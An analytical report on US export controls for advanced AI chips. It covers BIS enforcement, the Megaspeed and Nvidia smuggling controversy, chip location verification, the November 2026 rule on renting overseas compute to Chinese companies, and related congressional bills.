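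The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, also has little money. CNAS put its 2025 budget at $191 million, of which about $55 million was for enforcing export controls. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as the bureau took on controls against Russia and on AI chips. By comparison, CNAS estimates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three cases. The White House asked for $313 million for the bureau for the following year, an increase of 64%. Both parties in Congress also call the agency short of experts, according to the Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

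CNAS argued that a larger budget would pay for itself through fines, since several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties above $200 million. That assumes the government can collect the fines. It could collect them from a large server maker, but Hao Global had almost no assets.

### Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed is the second-largest case on Epoch AI's list, but prosecutors have not charged it. Megaspeed emerged in 2023 from an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Shilov in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In 2024, when its chief executive was Alice Huang (no relation to Nvidia's Jensen Huang), it committed to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 chips, according to reporting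 that Epoch AI quotes.

The purchases raised two legal questions. The first was whether Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, in which case the headquarters test would have required a licence for every chip. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and that its owner was headquartered outside China, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, a Vietnamese account of a New York Times investigation. The second question was whether Megaspeed had moved chips from its Malaysian and Indonesian data centres to China. It was generally legal to rent the chips to Chinese customers if the chips stayed in those data centres.

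Nvidia visited the sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, roughly 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The gap is suspicious but does not prove smuggling, since imported chips may be in storage or at sites the inspectors did not see.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025, after some of its attempts to inspect shipments were refused. That November, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that in 2026 he called his dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. These statements are hard to reconcile with the refused inspections, even if Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling.

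Commerce agents had meanwhile spent months investigating Megaspeed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that they continued until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. A transfer can be a sign that officials are taking a case more seriously, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. Commerce could still put Megaspeed on the Entity List after the transfer, but it did so only on November 23, 2026, some 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

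By then the case had become a political scandal. On October 29, the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, who had left Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair on November 8 and resigned as chief executive on November 12. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that month that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Beijing has called the espionage allegations unfounded.

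Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on November 23, the day Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies. Trump had pressed for Huang's return and took credit for it in a television interview, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. He also said Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, according to Western Standard's *Nvidia unanimously brings back Jensen Huang as CEO*. The criminal investigation of Megaspeed was still open, so Trump's statement will make it harder for the Justice Department to convince critics that any later decision about Nvidia was independent.

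### The installers in Nvidia's applications

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had criticised Nvidia's H200 applications for naming suspected smuggling fronts as installers. Many of the applications listed Maginfra, Beijing New Matrix Information Technologies or Aivres Systems for this role, according to Dhar, and Commerce approved sales involving all three.

Aivres is a genuine server supplier, but it is a subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese firm and exported billions of dollars of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. It is unclear whether Maginfra and New Matrix do any business. New York Times reporters who visited their offices in China found them empty. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that the managers of New Matrix's building had no record of the company, and that two analysts thought it might be a front for firms linked to a restricted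 private equity group.

An empty office proves little by itself, because companies sometimes work elsewhere or register an address before they move in. But an office is easy to check, and a licensing officer who cannot establish that an installer exists has no basis for accepting the exporter's claim that the risk of diversion is "low".

On April 6, 2026, Nvidia also applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. RedState, citing the Times and the research firm Strider Technologies, describes New Century as the Hong Kong subsidiary of a company in which Alice Huang's sister has a significant stake. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed ten months earlier. When it checked the new customer, Nvidia either missed the connection or did not consider it disqualifying.

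In its defence, Nvidia says the government authorised all its shipments. None of the approved H200s had shipped by May 11, so the applications do not show that any of these companies diverted a chip. But they suggest that BIS and Nvidia were each relying on the other to investigate the intermediaries.

### What Huang told Congress

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to House members under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed session on December 1, 2026. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, appeared the next day, and the lawmakers said he contradicted Huang. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, said afterwards that Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate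 committee* (2026).

At a public Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, Huang went further than he had before, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", and said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Nvidia was still investigating.

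Huang said he had learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he found out that Teter had cut off sales to it, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He said he had learned the details behind that decision only that week.

Export law treats wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Nvidia would not be liable merely because a distant buyer smuggled its chips, but it could be if its staff saw warning signs about a customer and chose not to look further. Mast used the language of this standard when he accused Huang of "willful blindness". The decision to cut off Megaspeed helps Nvidia because it shows that somebody acted on the warning signs. The harder question for Nvidia is what it knew before June 2025, while it was still selling to Megaspeed.

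### Using delay to locate a chip

Location verification could give investigators a way to check on chips without visiting a warehouse. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

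Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip that should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, replies to a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds, it can be at most 300 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and would take about 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The response time therefore rules out Shenzhen without relying on the owner's paperwork. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

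A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, because congestion, indirect cables and busy equipment all add delay. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply may be in Shenzhen or in a badly connected building in Johor. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a trusted server, but not that it is in China.

A location test also has to establish which chip is responding. If somebody copied the chip's secret key to another computer in Johor, that computer could pass the test while the chip was elsewhere, so the key must be very hard to extract from the hardware. The test may also be too imprecise near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, and a 3-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not show which side of the border the chip was on. The chip could also be moved after passing the test.

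A chip that stops responding might be broken, switched off or smuggled. The government can learn almost nothing from a missing response when owners have no duty to report, but such a duty would make it a reason to investigate. In the Super Micro case, thousands of servers that never responded after delivery would have been a strong warning, and replicas in a warehouse could not have produced signed replies.

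### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that estimates a chip's location, partly from network delays. The software is now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program sends data about the chips' location, health and use to an Nvidia cloud service. Nvidia says the program cannot switch a chip off or change how it works. Jacobs's *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* says the system is unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

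Nvidia has since made the software less voluntary. It reportedly first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. On November 30, 2026, the day before Huang's House testimony, it announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install the software. The neoclouds will use it to show BIS inspectors what equipment they have and where it is, and Nvidia will make its own site visits after delivery.

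Nvidia's announcement gave no timetable for the requirement and did not explain how the company would verify locations during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia named no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported.

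The software works on the H100 and H200, but it can prove a chip's identity cryptographically only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Epoch AI estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 belonged to the H100's generation. The requirement applies to cloud companies, so it would not have covered Hao Global, a shell company in Texas that bought chips from a supplier in North Carolina.

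Other proposals address that stage of the supply chain. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the government certify chip distributors and require exporters to use approved shipping companies that report to BIS. CNAS wanted BIS to make periodic proof of the chips' location a condition of export licences. The White House's AI plan directs officials to explore location verification, and its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, has confirmed that they are doing so, according to the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group that supports the idea.

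An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible, the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland writes. Nvidia opposed bills to make tracking compulsory, such as the Chip Security Act, which Congress may attach to its annual defence bill. The group's objection is much weaker now that Nvidia requires customers to install its own tracking software, which it calls a "new piece of technology" against smuggling. The objection still partly applies to stricter tracking, because software that works for a cooperative customer may not work against an owner who controls the machine and wants to deceive it.

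The security objection is that a compulsory channel between a data centre and an American company gives hackers a target and foreign buyers a reason to suspect a hidden switch, as China's regulator did with the H20 in 2025. Open-source code and the lack of a shut-off function partly address this, since customers can inspect the program and see what it sends. But without a shut-off function, the system couldn't stop a chip that has already reached China from working.

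Location verification cannot show who is using a chip. A chip that stays in Johor would pass every location check even if a company in Beijing were renting it over the internet.

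## Rented computing power and the rule of November 2026

A developer in Beijing can use a chip in Johor, Malaysia, over the internet. The developer signs a contract with the data centre's owner, uploads its code and training data, runs the job and downloads the finished model's weights. The chip stays in Malaysia and still belongs to the data centre's owner. For several years this let Chinese companies use chips they could not buy, and lawyers and data centre companies generally thought it was legal.

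### Why renting looked legal

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover rented computing power, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

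The headquarters test did not obviously change this. Since November 2023 it has required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever it operates. According to the National Law Review, the 2023 rule did not expressly address whether a chip in somebody else's data centre was "for" the tenant. The worldwide rule of January 2025 would have restricted rental for the largest training runs, but BIS abandoned it four months later. In 2025, trade lawyers wrote in the National Law Review that they suspected Commerce officials were worried about reopening a rental "loophole".

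In May 2025, BIS warned that some training for Chinese customers could put a foreign company on the Entity List "even where no violation of the EAR occurs", according to Akin Gump. This wording suggests that BIS thought renting out computing power for such training could be lawful.

### Data centres in Southeast Asia

As BIS tightened the controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand entered lists of the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved another 123.5 billion ringgit (about S$39 billion) of data centre and cloud projects, more than a third of all the investment it approved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

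It is unclear how much of this capacity serves Chinese tenants. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reports in *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that their demand has helped drive the boom. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said the large cloud companies in the country are mostly Western and use the capacity mainly for themselves. Trade figures do not resolve the question, because they often record where a company paid for a chip rather than where the chip runs. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but only 1% of the chips in use.

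The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. That would make them about as important as smuggled chips, which Epoch AI put at roughly a third of China's total at the end of 2025. These shares are hard to estimate because providers rarely disclose how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and because the computing power in China includes an unknown number of smuggled chips. The forecast for 2027 also depends on how many licences BIS now grants.

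### The guidance of May 31, 2026

After the decision not to enforce the worldwide rule, some exporters were unsure whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia could buy the chips without a licence. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters still need a licence to supply these subsidiaries. The requirement predates the worldwide rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule applies only to sales to other companies. Crowell & Moring (2026) advised exporters to trace who ultimately owns each customer, wherever it operates.

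Nobody knows how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Before the guidance appeared, Nvidia had applied for licences to supply subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, which suggests it thought the requirement was still in force, though resellers may have read the rules differently.

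The guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice". It did not mention renting, so a Chinese company that could not buy H100s through a Malaysian subsidiary could still rent them from a Malaysian owner.

### The new control on data centres

The rule that ended this took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls it a "logical extension" of the headquarters test. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies covered by the headquarters test. In practice, these are mostly Chinese companies. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exceptions apply. BIS justifies the rule by citing both the training and the running of advanced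 models, whereas in 2023 it concentrated on training.

The control applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million. For the H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s without exceeding the limit. The National Law Review gives the equivalents for newer chips.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
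| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia also sells B200s in racks of 72. Four of these racks come to about 10.4 million TPP, and a fifth exceeds the limit.

The limit is low by industry standards. It is less than half of what the abandoned worldwide rule would have let a single buyer import each year without a licence, and 758 H100s need only a little over a megawatt of power. A Chinese company that rented 757 H100s and ran them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the worldwide rule controlled model weights. But smaller training runs would still be practical. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, which 757 chips of the same speed could provide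 in about five months.

TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done, so the length of the rental does not matter. A tenant renting 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, while one renting 700 for three years does not.

The control does not cover data centres in the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. The National Law Review notes that the rule, as written, does not restrict a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia.

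### Linked sites and several tenants

An operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a tenant's chips among connected buildings. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which are sites connected by physical or digital networks that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a cloud company provides a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. Each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, but if the company runs them as one system, the total is about 12.7 million and the company needs a licence.

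The rule does not make clear whether an operator has to add together the computing power rented by several Chinese tenants in one data centre, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). If ten unrelated start-ups each rent 100 H100s, each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. An operator that wants to be safe will count the total, so it will have to track every Chinese customer's capacity, including the smallest.

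The wording leaves another gap. A Chinese company that rents 500 H100s from each of three unconnected operators has 1,500 chips, but no single operator provides more than 7.9 million TPP. Training one large model across three companies' data centres would be slow and awkward, but running a finished model would be fairly easy because each site could hold its own copy and serve different users.

### The customers' customers

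The limit covers indirect access, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a broker. It also covers computing power that a customer from an unrestricted country uses on a Chinese company's behalf. Holland & Knight explain that, according to the preamble, this includes cases where the customer trains models for the Chinese company, takes part in the training, or provides models to the company.

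Providing models is the broadest of these. If an Indonesian start-up rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand and sells its chatbot to a Chinese phone maker, the data centre's operator may be providing computing power "for" the phone maker. If the phone maker accounts for only a small part of the chatbot's use, the operator would have to decide how many of the 1,000 chips count.

BIS has made chip sellers responsible for much of the checking. A seller must obtain enough information about how the data centre screens its customers, including whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control them, directly or indirectly. BIS included control as well as ownership to catch companies that restructure or spin off a business to escape the headquarters test. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller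 resolves the doubt before shipping.

A chip company used to be fairly safe if it had no sign that a distant customer was breaking the rules. Under the presumption, missing information can now be enough to make a sale illegal. But many existing rental contracts give the data centre no right to ask who its customers' customers are, so operators may have to renegotiate them.

### When the tenant changes

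A data centre may buy its chips for local customers and find a Chinese tenant later. BIS treats such a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack under the same owner. The operator then needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original sale. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing.

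A company also cannot avoid the control by building American chips into a foreign server. US rules normally exempt some foreign-made products if their American content is small enough, but Morrison Foerster notes that nobody can use this exemption if they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government control transfers of items, and a new tenant who logs in from Beijing does not receive the chip. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access but has not become law. BIS can answer that it regulates what the owner does with a controlled chip, as it has long done with weapons uses. That argument is strong when a company is buying new chips for a Chinese tenant, but weaker when only the tenant named in a rental contract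 changes.

### Recommender systems

BIS exempted computing power that a data centre provides exclusively for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. These systems choose, for example, which products an online shop displays or which clip a video app plays next. BIS reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on recommendations.

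The exemption does not cover a system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, even if it also makes recommendations. A shopping app that suggests a jacket is exempt, for example, but it loses the exemption if it also writes a personal description of the jacket. Anyone using the exemption has to report to BIS on the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks they made. The same chips can run a chatbot just as well, so the report is useful only if the operator can tell what its tenant is running.

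The rule is inconsistent about recommender systems. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), one passage in the preamble lets data centres serve these systems without a licence for only 90 days. The regulation itself exempts them with no time limit. The text of a regulation normally prevails over its preamble, but Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

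### Ninety days for existing tenants

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. That leaves little time, since BIS's ordinary procedure can take 90 days even without delays, and the H200 licences took more than half a year by Nvidia's account.

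BIS did not define "significant volume", although WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12 million TPP. BIS also did not say which prohibition an operator would break by missing the deadline. If the chips were in place and the tenant was using them before November 19, there has been no new event that BIS could call a transfer. The only consequence stated in the rule is "future export restrictions". That threat may be enough to make operators comply, because a cloud company that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon have trouble finding tenants.

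### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, regardless of who will use them. BIS cites a higher than normal risk of diversion. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the previous two years had passed through Southeast Asia. That helps explain why the rule covers the four Southeast Asian countries, but not why it covers Brazil.

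BIS reviews these applications case by case. It considers national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country works with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Even an honest buyer in São Paulo has no control over the last two factors. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

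Companies are exempt from the licence requirement if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States. Amazon or Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for even a single H100. HeadTopics' *Singapore Assesses Impact of New US AI Chip Export Rules* describes the result as a two-tier environment. Each month, the exporter has to report the parties to every sale and the destination, number and total processing performance of the chips.

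The exemption applies only to the country requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP.

| Transaction | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys eight H100s for its own use in Malaysia | Yes |
| An American cloud company equips its Malaysian data centre with 10,000 B200s | No, but the exporter reports monthly |
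| The American company rents 500 of those B200s to a Chinese company | Yes, because they come to 18 million TPP |
| A Brazilian developer rents 5,000 H100s in Brazil from an American cloud company | No, unless it uses them for Chinese companies |
| A Chinese company's Brazilian subsidiary buys H100s | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

### Chip designers

A Chinese company might also design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it, while hiding that it is the customer. BIS already required factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted data-centre chips under 3A090.a. They could overcome the presumption in several ways, including by attesting to the chip's characteristics.

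The November rule removes some of these ways for designers that are in, or have their ultimate parent in, one of the five newly controlled countries or Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. Such a designer generally has to meet BIS's definition of "approved" or "authorized". If the designer has neither status, factories also need a licence to ship these chips to any destination.

Israel has a large chip design industry, and its companies may be the first affected. According to Holland & Knight, a designer can be "authorized" only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in one of two groups of close partners, A:1 and A:5. Israel is in neither group, so its designers face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. Israel has been exempt from the country requirement for Nvidia's best chips since 2023, so an Israeli company may find it easier to buy those than to have its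 own chips manufactured. Designers in Singapore and Brazil face the same difficulty.

### Was some renting illegal all along?

In the preamble, BIS states that the headquarters test has always covered more than sales to Chinese companies. It reads "for an entity" as including chips for a data centre whose "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user" is a Chinese company. On this reading, anyone who knowingly supplied chips to such a data centre without a licence after November 2023 broke the law. BIS encourages companies that did so to disclose their violations.

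The older test and the new limit cover different data centres:

- A data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 3,000 to Alibaba. Alibaba uses 30% of the capacity, so the older test does not apply, but 3,000 chips come to 47.5 million TPP and the operator needs a licence under the new limit.
- A data centre with 600 H100s rents 500 to a Chinese start-up. This is only 7.9 million TPP, below the new limit, but the start-up uses 83% of the capacity and the older test applies.

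The smaller data centre could even be worse off, because BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case but has applied a presumption of denial under the headquarters test since 2023.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had existed for years without anybody noticing. BIS's record supports these criticisms. In 2023 it asked cloud companies to comment on possible rules about rental and then imposed none. When it issued a warning in May 2025, it assumed that training models for Chinese customers could be lawful. Its guidance of May 2026 was entirely about the headquarters test, yet did not mention customers who rent computing power.

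BIS can reply that its 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the service of renting out computers, while the headquarters test concerns the sale of the chips. The two positions are compatible, at least in theory. If a company builds a data centre for ByteDance alone and orders every chip to ByteDance's specification, it is natural to call those chips "for" ByteDance. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud company whose Chinese customers happened to use 51% of its machines. The words "for an entity" don't suggest a 50% threshold, and a supplier in 2024 could not have known that BIS would set one two years later.

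Courts are reluctant to uphold penalties when an agency gave companies no fair notice of what it prohibited, so BIS might struggle to punish such a supplier. But the claim may still be effective without a court case, because data centre operators and chip sellers now depend on BIS for licences, and few will want to argue with it about past conduct while an application is pending. Katten recommends that companies speak to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

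### Obtaining chips in Kuala Lumpur, São Paulo and Singapore

A Malaysian AI developer that wants its own chips now needs a supplier with a licence. There is no national cap, but there is also no exemption for small orders like the one in the abandoned worldwide rule, which covered 1,699 H100s a year. The supplier has to submit a purchase order and show who owns the developer. If the developer plans to rent out spare capacity, the supplier also has to find out how the developer will screen its customers.

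Renting is much simpler, because the developer can use an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, Japan or the United States without a licence, as long as it is not working for Chinese companies. Hendrichs expects firms that rent from American cloud companies to be less affected. He thinks the rule will be harder on Singapore's traders in chips and servers, and on organisations that want to own their chips, such as telecoms companies, research institutes and government-backed AI projects. A national laboratory that wants to keep health records on its own machines, for instance, has to wait for a licence or trust an American cloud company with the records.

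Brazilian and Singaporean developers have the same choices, but a Singaporean developer may have more trouble proving that it is Singaporean. Many Chinese entrepreneurs have moved their companies to Singapore, and suppliers will want to know whether the ultimate parent is still in China, in which case the headquarters test applies.

Uncertainty may do as much harm as refusals. Hendrichs expects months of delay for new projects by companies with Chinese links, and said investors had put some Malaysian data centre deals on hold even before the rule appeared. Lenders cannot tell when a data centre will start to earn money if they do not know when its chips will arrive.

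Under the rule, a data centre may serve Chinese companies below the limit, and may apply for a licence to go above it. Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, quote a more absolute summary of Washington's message from Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies: "you can't have Chinese customers, period". Every Chinese customer does now bring paperwork and legal risk, so an operator with enough other customers may well refuse them all.

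### How governments responded

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore tracks how data centres in the country use advanced chips and could arrange for American officials to check them. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would act against businesses that used it to get around them. He was more worried about the chips that local firms need than about those that companies buy through Singapore and ship elsewhere. In a joint statement quoted in The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*, two ministries said they were exploring "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, then met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and the two agreed to work on practical arrangements.

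Such checks have limits. Singapore helped American officials make an on-site visit to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the dispute over the company's missing chips continued for more than a year afterwards.

Malaysia said it would comply with the new rule. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to follow it, and the government promised to tell them not to serve companies blacklisted by the United States. Amir Hamzah played down the economic effect. The bank CIMB estimated that growth in 2027 could be 0.19 percentage points lower in its worst case, in which data centres were disrupted for six months and a quarter of the capacity under construction was postponed. That is small compared with the growth of around 5% that the government expected in 2026, but CIMB still thought Malaysia had more to lose than any other country in Southeast Asia.

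Both governments had reason to be accommodating. BIS said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists possible consequences, including restrictions on such a country's exports to the United States and a lower status under the export rules.

China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to the rule by accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promising "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Rush Doshi, a former White House official responsible for China, attributed the rule to the scandal over Jensen Huang. Huang acknowledged the affair only a few days before BIS published the 132-page rule, so officials almost certainly began writing it earlier, though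 the scandal may well explain why it came out that week.

Beijing could also penalise the data centres for complying. In May 2025 its commerce ministry warned that companies applying American restrictions on Huawei's chips might violate China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Okun and Viterale think it could take the same approach here. A Singaporean cloud company with business in the United States and China might then break American law if it kept a Chinese tenant, and Chinese law if it turned the tenant away.

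## Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Nearly all the limits on selling or renting AI chips to Chinese companies are regulations or letters from BIS, so officials can withdraw them without a vote in Congress. Four months after publishing the worldwide rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it, and the agency went from restricting the H20 to licensing it in about the same time. Members of both parties have tried to write some of the limits into law by attaching them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy. Congress has passed one every year for at least half a century, so supporters of a chip bill would rather attach it to the defence bill than wait for a separate vote.

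### The GAIN AI Act of 2025

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the first serious attempt, the GAIN AI Act. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to any country outside three groups of partner countries, and exporters had to certify that American buyers got priority. It also set a policy of denying licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a threshold less than a third of the H200's score.

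The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its defence bill for fiscal 2026. In Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025), Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a major win for competitiveness and security. But House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare. President Trump announced the H200 sales that December.

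A year later, Eastland reports, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the best chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight a bill meant to ensure that. Huang said he did not know the details of the bill and did not recall calling it "detrimental" to the United States, although he had told reporters it was.

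BIS's January 2026 rule preserved the idea of putting American buyers first by making exporters certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Banks says the rule incorporated the core principles of his bill, but it abandoned the policy of denial, since its purpose was to make H200 licences possible. BIS could also repeal the certification requirement at any time.

### Two tiers of chips in the AI OVERWATCH Act

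Elizabeth Warren is the Democratic co-lead on Banks's next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced on April 30, divides data-centre chips into two tiers. BIS would have to deny every licence to supply upper-tier chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to any company headquartered in those countries. It could grant licences for lower-tier chips after notifying Congress.

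A chip is in the upper tier if it meets any of these conditions:

- Its TPP is 21,000 or more.
- Its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 21 or more. The H200's density is about 19.4.
- Its maker first marketed it after January 1, 2026, and it reaches BIS's 2023 thresholds, such as a TPP of 4,800.

The lower tier also includes chips with fast memory, even if their processors are too slow to fall under 3A090. The threshold is 1,400 gigabytes per second, about a third of the H20's memory speed. The bill would put into law a memory-speed test, which the 2023 thresholds left out and BIS applied to the H20 only by letter.

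| Data-centre chip | TPP | Licence for China under the April text |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Possible, after notice to Congress |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Possible, after notice to Congress |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | Possible, after notice to Congress |
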